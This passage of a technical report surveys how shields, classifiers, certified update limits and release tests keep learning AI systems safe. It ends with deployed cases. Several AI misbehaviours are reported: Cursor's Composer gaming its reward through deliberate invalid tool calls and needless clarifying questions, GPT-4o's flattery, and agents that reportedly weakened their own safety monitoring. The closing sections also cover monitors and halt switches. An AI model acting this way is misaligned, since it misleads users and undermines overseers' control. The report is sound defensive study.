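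A shield of this kind needs data about actions that it may be blocking. Suppose the limit on accident risk is 20%, and the shield's interval for the risk of some action runs from 10% to 30%. A cautious shield blocks the action. The agent then never tries it, so the interval never narrows and the shield keeps blocking an action that may be safe. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows the action, which will cause too many accidents if the true risk is 30%.

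Brorholt and colleagues' solution is to let the agent ignore the shield occasionally. At each step, it has a 5% chance of picking at random from all actions, including the blocked ones. Over a 100-step episode, the chance of at least one random pick is 99.4%. That is acceptable in a simulator, but improving the shield this way on a robot beside a staircase would mean sometimes leaving the robot unprotected.

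Designers must also choose how strict a shield should be at the start. Brorholt and colleagues' cautious shield begins by treating almost every action as unsafe and allowing only those that look least bad. The shield in Tappler, Pranger and colleagues' *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) instead allows every action until the agent has collected enough experience to build a model. This method needs no map of possible outcomes, but the agent has no protection during its first round of learning.

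Learning also lets the policy influence its own shield without tampering with it, because what the shield permits comes to depend on where the policy goes. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the agent found a high-reward but imperfect route early and used it often. The shield collected plenty of data there, so its intervals narrowed and the route looked safer than alternatives the agent had hardly tried. The shield then kept the agent on that route, and 8.3% of episodes were unsafe, although the shield's threshold was 5%.

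Updating the shield more often did not reliably reduce unsafe episodes. When the researchers updated it every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 7.0% to 12.9% in the aircraft task but fell from 8.2% to zero in the gravity task. Updates can also disrupt the policy. In three of the tasks, reward dropped after the first update because the agent had to adapt to a different set of available actions.

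*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids some of this danger by giving the learner a verified fallback. As in a predictive safety filter, engineers supply a backup controller and a region in which it can keep the system safe. The shield learns to predict how the system moves and estimates how uncertain those predictions are. It allows the policy's action only if the backup controller could then almost certainly return the system to that region within a set number of steps.

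At the end of training, this shield had no violations in any of ten simulated tasks, each run five times. There were temporary violations earlier, while the model's uncertainty estimates were still poor. The underlying policy remained unsafe without the shield, as other experiments on filter-trained policies would suggest. The shield could also greatly reduce performance. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart moving at a target speed, the shielded agent scored 30.7, whereas constrained policy optimization scored 152 and was safe 98% of the time. On a hopping robot with 11 state dimensions, the shield intervened at every step, so the robot stayed upright for the whole episode but was under the backup controller's control throughout.

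This method may also fail on a slippery floor. The engineers verified the backup controller and its safe region for particular dynamics. If the floor changes, the shield can learn a new model of how the robot moves, but the method does not recompute the region, which may no longer be safe.

Of these methods, only the fear field was tested on a change during a run. Kwon and colleagues changed conditions between episodes, and the other studies kept the environment fixed. Their results show that a shield can learn an unfamiliar environment, which is easier than detecting that a familiar one has changed.

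### Harms that no rule states

Even with a perfect model, a constraint does not prevent a harm that its rule leaves out. The office robot's rule about the stairwell, for example, does not stop it from parking in front of a fire exit. This may not matter at first if the original policy always returns the robot to its charging point, but further training for speed could teach it to wait wherever the next delivery is likely to start, even if that is in front of a fire exit.

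Designers may know what they want to prevent but be unable to state it in a form that a shield can check. Shperberg, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Rule-Based Shield*, give the example of a self-driving car. The rule "never collide" is easy to write, but checking whether an action could lead to a collision later can take too much computation. Designers therefore write narrower rules, about following distance for example, and have to foresee every kind of mistake the rules must cover.

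Shperberg and colleagues propose keeping a list of rules and adding to it after each accident. When a simulated car crashes, an expert examines the record, identifies the action that caused the crash and writes a rule that blocks it and similar actions. The rules apply to every task and to every car that shares the list. In their driving simulations, fewer than 30 rules prevented all the types of collision that had occurred during training. The list is stored outside the policy, so later training cannot erase it.

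They expect the work to shrink quickly as new kinds of mistake become rare. That is true for common mistakes, but they also assume a long-tailed distribution of hazards, in which many kinds are each very rare. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of accident, each with a one in 100,000 chance of occurring on any trip. The total risk is 1% per trip. After 10,000 trips, the cars will have had about 95 accidents, each of a different kind, and experts will have written a rule against each. The remaining risk is still about 0.9% per trip.

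Writing rules after accidents also requires someone to recognise the harm. A crash is obvious, but a service agent can give slightly bad financial advice for months before anyone counts it as an accident. If the first accident of its kind is fatal, a rule written afterwards cannot help the victim.

### Classifiers as external filters

For language models, there is usually no exact rule to enforce, so the external filter is usually a trained classifier, a second model that reads the request, the reply or both and estimates whether they are harmful. Even with frozen weights, the classifier has no proof comparable to a shield's. Its reliability is measured as an error rate, which depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

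Suppose a frozen classifier misses 1% of harmful replies in English and 20% in a language that was rare in its training data. If 2% of harmful replies are in the second language, the overall miss rate is 1.4%. If the service expands abroad and that share grows to 30%, the miss rate rises to 6.7%, although the classifier hasn't changed. A new topic, or an update that changes the guarded model's writing style, can have the same effect. Operators who report one overall figure may overlook the change, because their test set still consists mostly of easy English cases.

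A frozen filter can also keep working well while the agent changes. In Cheng and colleagues' tool-use tests, GPT-5.2 became less trustworthy as it accumulated memories, but adding an external guard prevented this. Those memories came from harmless tasks, so the agent had drifted but had not learned to exploit the guard's mistakes.

Operators can retrain a classifier when new topics appear. But the classifier can forget old cases just as the policy can, so it needs the same precautions, such as replaying earlier examples. If the retraining data come from conversations that the classifier allowed and nobody reported, any harmful ones it missed will be included as examples of safe behaviour.

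A trained disposition to avoid harming people may lead a model to decline a request that no designer anticipated, because the request resembles others the model has learned to refuse. A list of rules cannot do this. A classifier can to some extent, since it also generalises from examples, but it often receives only a single message, while the model it monitors has the whole conversation and its tool results. In the example of the robot at the fire exit, a general habit of keeping passages clear could prevent a harm that the stairwell rule does not cover.

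Learned dispositions are fragile for the same reason they are broad, since a model can generalise as widely from bad examples as from good ones, as in emergent misalignment. Training the policy on bad examples does not change a frozen classifier. This is a reason to use both, so that the classifier covers known harms that must stay blocked and the disposition covers cases that nobody listed. The combination helps most when the two fail on different inputs, but they may share gaps if developers trained both on the same examples.

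### Selection pressure on an imperfect filter

A learning policy changes in response to whatever earns reward, which can include a filter's mistakes. New topics and slippery floors, by contrast, arise independently of the filter's weaknesses.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible harmful actions and a filter blocks 990 of them. If a policy picks among them at random, the filter misses 1%. Now suppose that the ten missed actions earn a high reward and the blocked ones earn nothing. Training makes the rewarded actions more likely. If each round doubles their probability relative to the blocked ones, their share of the policy's harmful proposals after k rounds is

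10 · 2ᵏ / (10 · 2ᵏ + 990).

| Rounds of training | Share of harmful proposals that pass the filter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 91% |

The filter still blocks the same 990 actions, but it now stops few of this policy's harmful proposals. If the policy makes 200 harmful proposals a day, two get through at first and about 182 after ten rounds. Selection raises the chance that each harmful proposal passes. The loss of caution behind a filter is a separate problem, because it increases the number of unsafe proposals without changing that chance.

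The policy can learn to exploit the gap if it tries one of the ten actions by accident and receives more reward than it does for the harmless alternatives. It does not need to know about the filter or intend to get round it. If a harmless action brings just as much reward, training does little to push the policy towards the gap. Researchers call the general problem *over-optimisation*. A learned estimate of safety or quality may be accurate for typical behaviour, but optimising against it favours cases where the estimate is wrong.

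Brorholt and colleagues ran experiments with different planning horizons. Their shield checks a fixed number of steps ahead, so it can miss a danger further away. The table gives the average reward and the share of unsafe episodes for the trained policies in two of their tasks.

| How far the shield looks ahead | Two roads: reward | Two roads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
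| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 125 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 5.21 | 2.7% |

In the task with two roads, a shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead was no better than no shield. It left the risky road open, and the policy learned to take that road because it gave more reward. An agent that chose a road at random would have run about half the risk. In the gravity task, each improvement to the shield lowered the reward, so part of the policy's earlier reward came from taking risks that the weaker shields failed to detect.

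Selection can also happen inside a filter. Kwon and colleagues' shield scores several candidate actions and chooses from those with the highest scores. Suppose all the candidates are equally safe and the scores contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The best of 10 scores would overstate the true clearance by about 0.15 m on average, and the best of 50 by about 0.22 m. With more candidates, the shield is more likely to find a safe action, but also more likely to pick one that only looks safe. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, the number of candidates had no consistent effect on safety, which they attribute partly to prediction errors.

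Engineers can find the ten missed actions and retrain the filter to block them, but the policy then trains against the new filter and may find other gaps. A fixed rule that covers the most serious harms limits how much the policy can gain from any gap that remains. Removing the reward for exploiting gaps also helps. If the refund agent gets no reward for a high rating that follows an unjustified refund, training no longer encourages it to learn which refunds pass the filter.

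To detect this problem, operators have to examine a random sample of the actions that passed the filter. The filter's original test result cannot reveal it because the test used an earlier policy's proposals, and a count of blocked actions cannot reveal it because the count falls as the policy moves towards the filter's gaps. If a random sample of 300 passed actions contains no harmful ones, operators can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passed actions are harmful. That figure applies only to the version of the policy that produced the sample, so a system that updates its weights every two hours would need a new sample after every update.

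## Can the updates themselves be constrained?

Engineers can constrain updates, and in very small systems they can prove that no permitted update will make the policy unsafe on a task it has already learned. An update constraint limits how learning may change the policy's parameters, so safe behaviour stays in the policy and the system needs no shield or mask while it runs. The methods available for larger systems are weaker, and some come with no proof.

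### A box of safe policies

SafeAdapt, the method that Anisimov and colleagues proposed in April 2026, has three steps:

1. Label the unsafe actions. An engineer writes a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading straight to a forbidden state. A program applies the rule to every state and lists the safe actions in each dangerous state, meaning one with at least one unsafe action.
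2. Find the box. For each parameter, an algorithm calculates a range around its current value. Every combination of values within these ranges must produce a policy that picks a safe action in every listed state.
3. Clip the updates. The policy then trains on the new task with any gradient-based algorithm. After each step, the training code moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest end of the range.

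The second step is the hardest because nobody can test all of the infinitely many policies in a box. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) introduced the technique for classifiers, using *interval bound propagation*, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If an input is 2 and its weight may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, their product lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Carrying such ranges through the network layer by layer gives the lowest and highest possible score for each action.

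For example, suppose the office robot at the stairwell door has a policy with two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. It can only turn away or drive forward, and it chooses the action with the higher score. Turning scores θ₁ + θ₂ and driving forward always scores 1, so the policy is safe when θ₁ + θ₂ > 1. Both parameters are now 1. If they may move up or down by at most α₁ and α₂, the lowest possible score for turning is 2 − α₁ − α₂, which must stay above 1. The algorithm maximises log α₁ + log α₂ to find the largest box, which here gives just under 0.5 for each. Both parameters must therefore stay between about 0.5 and 1.5.

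If training for speed moves the parameters to (0.7, 0.2), turning scores 0.9 and the robot drives through the door. Clipping raises the second parameter to about 0.5, so turning scores 1.2 and the robot stays out. Unlike with EWC, the size of the speed reward makes no difference.

### The bound behind the certificate

The certificate has to show that the policy's most probable action is safe in every listed state. That is hard to optimise directly, because the most probable action switches abruptly as the parameters change. Anisimov and colleagues instead use the total probability of the safe actions, which changes smoothly. They prove that if a state has M safe actions and their total probability is above M/(1 + M), the most probable action is safe.

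The proof is that if the M safe actions have a total probability above M/(1 + M), their average probability is above 1/(1 + M), so the probability of at least one of them must be too. The unsafe actions share the remaining probability, which is less than 1/(1 + M), so none of them can be the most probable.

With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 0.75. If the safe actions total 0.76, the best of them has at least 0.253 and the unsafe action has 0.24. A policy with a total below the threshold can be either safe or unsafe. For example, a total of 0.70 could consist of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.15, which makes the policy safe, or of 0.24, 0.23 and 0.23, which leaves the unsafe action with the highest value, 0.30. The method may therefore reject some safe policies, but it never certifies an unsafe one.

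To cover all the states at once, the algorithm takes the largest M in the list and requires the lowest total across every state and every policy in the box to exceed the threshold. Interval bound propagation never overestimates this total, so the certificate remains valid even though the ranges are approximate.

Labels based on the next step are enough only because the method also requires every dangerous state to have a safe action. The robot can then always avoid the next forbidden state, by the same induction that supports a shield. A heavy robot that needs several steps to brake would not meet this requirement. For such cases, Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield, whose calculation already covers more steps.

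### Results on small grids

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones. The holes and apples move when the task changes. They trained each policy on the first task, gave it extra safety training until it acted safely in every dangerous state, and then trained it on the second task. They compared SafeAdapt with plain training and with EWC, using ten random seeds. The table shows how safe the policies were on the first task after this second round of training.

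| Environment | Safe trajectories: plain | Safe trajectories: EWC | Safe trajectories: SafeAdapt | Safe choice in dangerous states: plain | Safe choice in dangerous states: EWC | Safe choice in dangerous states: SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, standard 4 × 4 | 10% | 60% | 100% | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 4 × 4 | 0% | 30% | 100% | 53% | 67% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 6 × 6 | 0% | 10% | 100% | 52% | 74% | 100% |
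| Frozen Lake, diagonal 8 × 8 | 0% | 12% | 100% | 49% | 79% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 93% | 100% |

On the standard map, plain training left the policy safe in 88% of dangerous states, but only 10% of trajectories were safe, because a single wrong choice on the usual route is enough to put the agent in a hole. In Poisoned Apple, the wrong choices were off the usual route, so every trajectory was safe even though the policy had lost some of its safe behavior. A test that only ran the agent from its normal starting point would have missed this loss.

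On the new task, SafeAdapt matched plain training except on the largest map, where it reached the goal in 88% of runs and the other methods reached it in every run. The certificate protects safety but not performance on the first task. In Poisoned Apple, the reward on that task fell from 1.96 to 0.91 with both SafeAdapt and plain training.

The percentages for EWC and plain training are rough because each run seems to contribute a single path through the maze, so 10% means one run in ten. The largest map's 12% and 88% fit eight runs better than ten, so some runs may be missing. SafeAdapt's 100% depends much less on the number of runs, because the proof predicts it. The researchers tried only one penalty weight for EWC, and a different weight might have protected the old task better.

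### What the certificate adds to a mask

The certificate covers only the old task. When the holes move, it doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid the new ones, either while it learns or afterwards. Engineers would have to label the new task as well and calculate a second box.

It also needs a finite list of states and applies only to the exact inputs on that list. A robot that sees the stairwell door through a camera receives a slightly different image every time, so no list could cover them all. The certificate assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. An agent that sometimes picks other actions to explore, as most reinforcement learning agents do during training, could still choose an unsafe one.

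The more awkward objection is that an engineer could build an action mask from the same list of safe actions. A mask needs no box, doesn't limit what the policy can learn elsewhere, and also works when the agent explores. It is the simpler choice if it can run reliably for as long as the system is in use.

The certificate helps when the mask might be missing, since a policy trained behind a mask is often unsafe without it. A policy inside the box stays safe on the old task even if the mask fails or someone copies the policy to a machine without one. The policy also needs no labels at runtime. An auditor can check an update by comparing each parameter with its range, without running the robot.

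The two can be combined, so that the mask protects the robot while it explores and the box protects the underlying policy. But any mistake in the labels affects both.

### When the box holds no good policy

Anisimov and colleagues point out that the box may contain no policy that performs the new task well. In the two-parameter example, suppose the best policy for the new task is (3, −1), which is safe because turning scores 2, but is far outside the box. Clipping would keep the policy at about (1.5, 0.5) no matter how long training continued. The set of safe policies is a large region with a slanted edge, and a box can cover only part of it.

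Deep networks make this worse. The ranges grow at each layer because the calculation includes combinations of extreme values that could never occur together. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that a deep network's early layers may be almost frozen as a result. In most of their experiments, they avoided the problem by updating only the last layer. In one, they trained a small hate-speech classifier on text representations from commercial language models, then adapted it to five other datasets. The certificates guaranteed useful minimum accuracy on the original dataset, but they covered only updates to the added classifier, not to the language model itself. SafeAnchor's gradient projection constrains updates inside a language model, but without a certificate.

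Even a large box can let the wrong weights move. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their algorithm tended to widen the ranges of weights that hardly mattered and leave the useful ones fixed. On a digit-recognition test, accuracy on the second task was only 0.20. When they used sample data from the second task to choose which weights could move, accuracy rose to 0.73. Without such data, their best result was 0.39. An operator who can predict what the system will need to learn can therefore make a much better box, but systems often keep learning because nobody can predict that.

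To protect several tasks, the updates must stay where all the tasks' boxes overlap. Some overlap always remains, because the current policy lies in every box, but each added task can only shrink it. A designer who keeps some old data can instead calculate one box for all the tasks together.

When the possible situations can't be listed in full, the certificate is statistical. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify average accuracy on a random sample and subtract a margin for chance. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or 3.9 percentage points, so a certified accuracy of 94% on the sample guarantees about 90% in general. This kind of certificate could guarantee a chatbot's minimum refusal rate, but not that it would refuse any particular request.

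### Limiting how far behaviour may move

A limit on behaviour avoids the need for labels. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, start with a base policy that tests have shown to be fairly safe. They then limit how much more likely the new policy may make any action:

π_new(a|s) / π_base(a|s) ≤ α, for every state and action.

If the base policy breaks the safety rule in at most a fraction ε of episodes, and an episode lasts at most T steps, the new policy breaks it in at most a fraction ε · α^T. The probability of an episode is a product that includes one action probability per step. Each action probability can grow by a factor of at most α, so every unsafe episode becomes at most α^T times as likely.

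The bound needs no model of the environment, but it grows very quickly with α and the length of the episode. In Cloete and colleagues' test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps without hitting a hazard. About 10,000 trial episodes showed that the base policy failed at most 0.9% of the time. With α = 1.12, an action with a probability of 0.50 can rise only to 0.56, yet the bound on the failure rate is already about 10%. In return, the robot reached its goal 2.1% faster. At α = 1.25 the bound is almost 100%, and for an episode of 100 steps, even α = 1.05 would make it useless.

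The policies were much safer in tests than the bound suggests. As the bound rose from 0.9% to 100%, the failure rate measured over 1,000 episodes stayed below about 2.5%. The limit on behaviour may therefore be useful even when its guarantee is too weak to rely on, but engineers would have to establish that by testing.

SPoRt is also closer to a filter than SafeAdapt is. At every step, a program compares the trained policy with the frozen base policy and replaces the trained policy with the closest permitted one. Without that program, the bound doesn't apply. The bound also assumes that the environment stays the same, or that engineers can put an upper limit on how much it has changed.

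### Keeping the safety cost on a real robot

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the best physical test of a learned constraint under further training. They trained a robot arm in simulation to reach four targets without turning its joints past a safety limit. To prepare it for reality, they varied the simulated joints and added noise to the arm's observations. They then continued training on the real arm, one target at a time, with or without the safety cost and with or without EWC, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

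In two of these combinations, the policy first learned a constraint and then trained on reward alone, which fills a gap in the studies of simulated robots. In both, the arm began to overshoot its targets and hit the joint limits, and it did not recover. EWC did not prevent this, even though it was protecting the parameters of a policy that had learned to respect the limits.

The test was demanding. The arm lost points at every step in proportion to its distance from the target, and hitting a joint limit ended the episode and stopped the losses, so training on reward alone may have favoured hitting the limit. The test also used a single EWC weight.

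When training kept the safety cost, the arm stayed within its limits on average, even though the researchers had made the permitted cost ten times stricter. Without EWC, it adapted to the current target but did worse on the other three. Only training with both the safety cost and EWC improved overall performance across the four targets. With both, the arm adapted more slowly after each switch, which could matter if the old policy is unsafe in the new conditions.

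In a second task, the arm had to grasp a box without colliding with its stand. After adaptation with both methods, the average safety cost fell to zero and the success rate on the real robot rose from 20% to 60%. With five seeds, that increase may mean three successes instead of one.

This approach offers no guarantee, and the arm has to incur some safety cost to learn from it. Josifovski and colleagues also assume that real conditions stay within the range covered in simulation, and their system cannot detect when conditions leave that range. But the approach works on a physical robot with continuous movements, which SafeAdapt cannot yet handle. The practical lesson for operators who can still measure violations after deployment is to keep the safety cost in the training signal.

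### Testing every update

The most general update constraint is to test each new version before release and return to the previous one if it fails. This works for any policy and needs no access to its parameters. The strength of the constraint depends on the number of test trials.

Suppose a new version of the office robot passes the stairwell door n times without driving through it. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of n safe passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

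(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 safe passes, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Drug regulators use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

A failure rate of 0.1% is still high for a robot that passes the door 100 times a day, since it allows about a 10% chance of an accident each day. To show that the robot would average less than one accident a year, the operator would need about 110,000 safe passes.

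Every new version also needs its own test. If each pass takes a minute, 3,000 passes take 50 hours, so a system that updates every two hours would need 25 robots testing new versions full-time. Trials in a simulator are much easier to run, but they only bound the failure rate in the simulator, which may not include the polished floor or the new carpet.

Frequent updates also give unsafe versions more chances to pass by luck. A version with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials. If the learning process produced 12 such versions in a day, the chance that at least one would pass would be 46%. Requiring more trials fixes this with fairly little extra work per version. To keep the chance of releasing any unsafe version below 5% over a year of two-hourly updates, each version would need about 11,400 trials, less than four times as many. Most of the work comes from repeating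 the test for every version.

A strict test also rejects many good updates. A version that fails an average of once in 5,000 trials is five times safer than the limit, but it has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. If it does, the operator keeps the old version and loses the improvement.

Checking only that each version is about as good as the last can fail, though it might seem like less work. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) show how in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They simulated a diagnostic program with two measures of accuracy, the share of sick patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. An update could pass if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than five percentage points. Each proposed update lowered one measure slightly and raised the other by half as much,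 alternating which one it lowered.

When the test compared each update with the latest approved version, both measures fell from about 0.79 to 0.72 over 200 rounds, because losses that looked acceptable at each step added up. When the test compared each update with all earlier approved versions, both measures stayed at about 0.78. Comparing updates only with the original version also prevented most of the decline, but in another simulation it allowed the program to lose later improvements. The equivalent precaution for a safety rule is to hold every version to the same fixed limit on failures.

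Feng and colleagues' stricter test worked only while conditions were stable enough for old results to predict new ones. In a simulation where the better version kept changing, it approved updates that were worse on average, and accuracy over the whole run was 0.69, compared with 0.71 for the original program.

Returning to an earlier version has a similar weakness. The operator can restore the old parameters exactly, but they may no longer suit a building with a new floor or a moved stairwell. The operator also has to notice the failure first, and restoring the old version does not undo an accident that has already happened. It is safer to keep several earlier versions and retest them in current conditions, so that a suitable one is ready when an update fails.

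A certified box could remove the need for some retesting. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues developed their method partly because complete retesting is often too slow or expensive, or requires data that no longer exist. An update inside the box needs no new trials on the old task, so the operator could run all new trials under the conditions that have changed.

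## What do deployed systems that keep learning rely on?

Companies that train their products on user behavior rely mainly on tests before each release, monitoring afterwards and the option of restoring an earlier version. The fullest public accounts concern Microsoft's chatbot Tay, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the coding models of the software company Cursor. None of these accounts describes a shield with a proof or a certified limit on updates.

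### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 as an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Within a day it was posting abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Microsoft had prepared for abuse. Its *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes extensive filtering, studies with diverse groups of users, and stress tests. The company also had experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that about 40 million people were using in China. But a group of Twitter users coordinated an attack that exploited a vulnerability the preparations had missed.

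The evidence that Tay learned bad behaviour from its users is incomplete, although people often cite Tay as an example. Microsoft's explanation does not describe the vulnerability. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that a company spokesperson blamed users who had abused Tay's "commenting skills", and that Tay began by parroting and went on to generate offensive posts of its own. Parroting requires no learning, since a frozen chatbot can repeat what it is told. The later posts fit learning better, though a frozen model can also produce offensive text if the conversation steers it there.

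Tay's filters were tested in user studies, where people have little reason to organise an attack, so the tests covered milder inputs than Tay received on Twitter. This change in inputs would have defeated the same filters even if Tay had learned nothing.

### A reward that favoured flattery

OpenAI has given the clearest public account of learning that weakened a constraint. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were skewed towards pleasing users. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

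OpenAI retrained GPT-4o periodically rather than continuously. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Each update used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and well liked. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

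OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen even though the primary signal stays in place. If that signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9, a weighted average of the two can favor the flattering reply.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
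|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours honesty until the weight on user ratings passes one third, and then it favours flattery. Two changes that each moved a fifth of the weight to user ratings would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make training favour flattery. OpenAI reports a similar case. It tested changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness separately, and each looked beneficial, but it thinks the combination may have shifted the model towards flattery. It published no experiment that isolates the effect of each change.

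OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results. But OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, which is a different danger from a model agreeing too readily with a distressed person.

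A more serious weakness of the A/B test was that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used, so a good result was not independent evidence that the answers had improved.

Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The update had good scores, and OpenAI released it despite these impressions. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said that it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the scores look good.

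The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt was faster because it left the model's parameters alone, but OpenAI used it only to reduce the harm until the old version was back. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a fault that lasted less than a week could still affect many of them.

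### New versions every few hours

Cursor updates its models much more often. Its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, completes a training cycle in about two hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that they first considered filtering suggestions with a separate model, which would predict whether the user would accept each one and hide those unlikely to be accepted. GitHub's rival tool Copilot worked this way in 2022, using a small model with 11 inputs to hide any suggestion that scored below 15%.

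Cursor instead trained Tab itself to stay silent when it had nothing useful to suggest. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and silence earns zero. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so showing a suggestion pays only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor.

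The same choice arises with safety rules, although unwanted suggestions are an annoyance rather than a danger. An engineer can raise a filter's threshold from 25% to 40% by editing one number, and the change takes effect at once. To do the same with Tab, the engineer would have to change the rewards to 0.60 and −0.40, retrain the model, and measure whether it had learned the new threshold. But Tab's decision can use everything the model has learned about the code, while Copilot's filter used 11 features.

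Tab's training method also requires fast releases. The method's calculation is valid only for suggestions made by the version in training, so each new version has to reach users before the next training step can begin. A week of safety tests on every version would pause learning for a week per version.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe using the same approach for Cursor's Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. They collect billions of tokens from users' sessions, turn the users' reactions into rewards and adjust all the model's weights. They then use a set of evaluations to check the new version for significant regressions, and release it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied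 follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The first was to make invalid tool calls, such as a badly formed command to open a file. The training system originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer received no penalty for them and learned to make them deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. This probably happened because each penalty for a failed attempt made every alternative slightly more probable, and an invalid call was the only alternative that never incurred a penalty. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

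The second exploit was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and Composer could not lose points for code it didn't write. It learned to ask the user a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Some such questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

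Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are a bigger risk in live training than in simulation but are also more likely to be caught. A simulator just records a higher score, while real users complain when the work isn't done, which alerts developers to the exploit. This is persuasive for faults that users notice, but a programmer who overlooks a security flaw will keep the edit, and the reward will count it as a success. If Composer drifted towards code that was quick to write but insecure, its scores for retained edits and user satisfaction could both improve.

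### Monitors and off switches

An agent can also weaken a constraint through its actions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that the company had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

A monitor of this kind is an architectural constraint if we consider only its parameters, because the agent's training does not change them. But if the agent has permission to edit the monitor's settings or the code that connects it, the monitor's protection depends on the agent's disposition to leave it alone, which is a learned constraint. For an agent with tools, engineers therefore need to check whether either the training signal or the agent's own actions can change the mechanism. Access permissions can block changes through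 the agent's actions, provided that the agent cannot change the permissions as well.

OpenAI's halt system is an attempt to put the off switch out of reach. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job running a model on the company's research infrastructure, including the jobs that generate training data. Once someone decides to stop a job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. Two design choices make the system more robust:

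- The halt acts in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, attributes the 35-second delay to temporarily stored permissions, which the infrastructure has to recheck.
- If Control Room itself fails, the models' output stops too. An agent or a fault that brought the system down would therefore halt the work instead of freeing it from control.

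Stopping on failure suits language models because they can nearly always stay silent, and silence is usually safe. A drone whose controller stops in mid-air needs a backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture. Even for a language model, stopping cannot undo actions the agent has already taken, and it may leave a task half finished.

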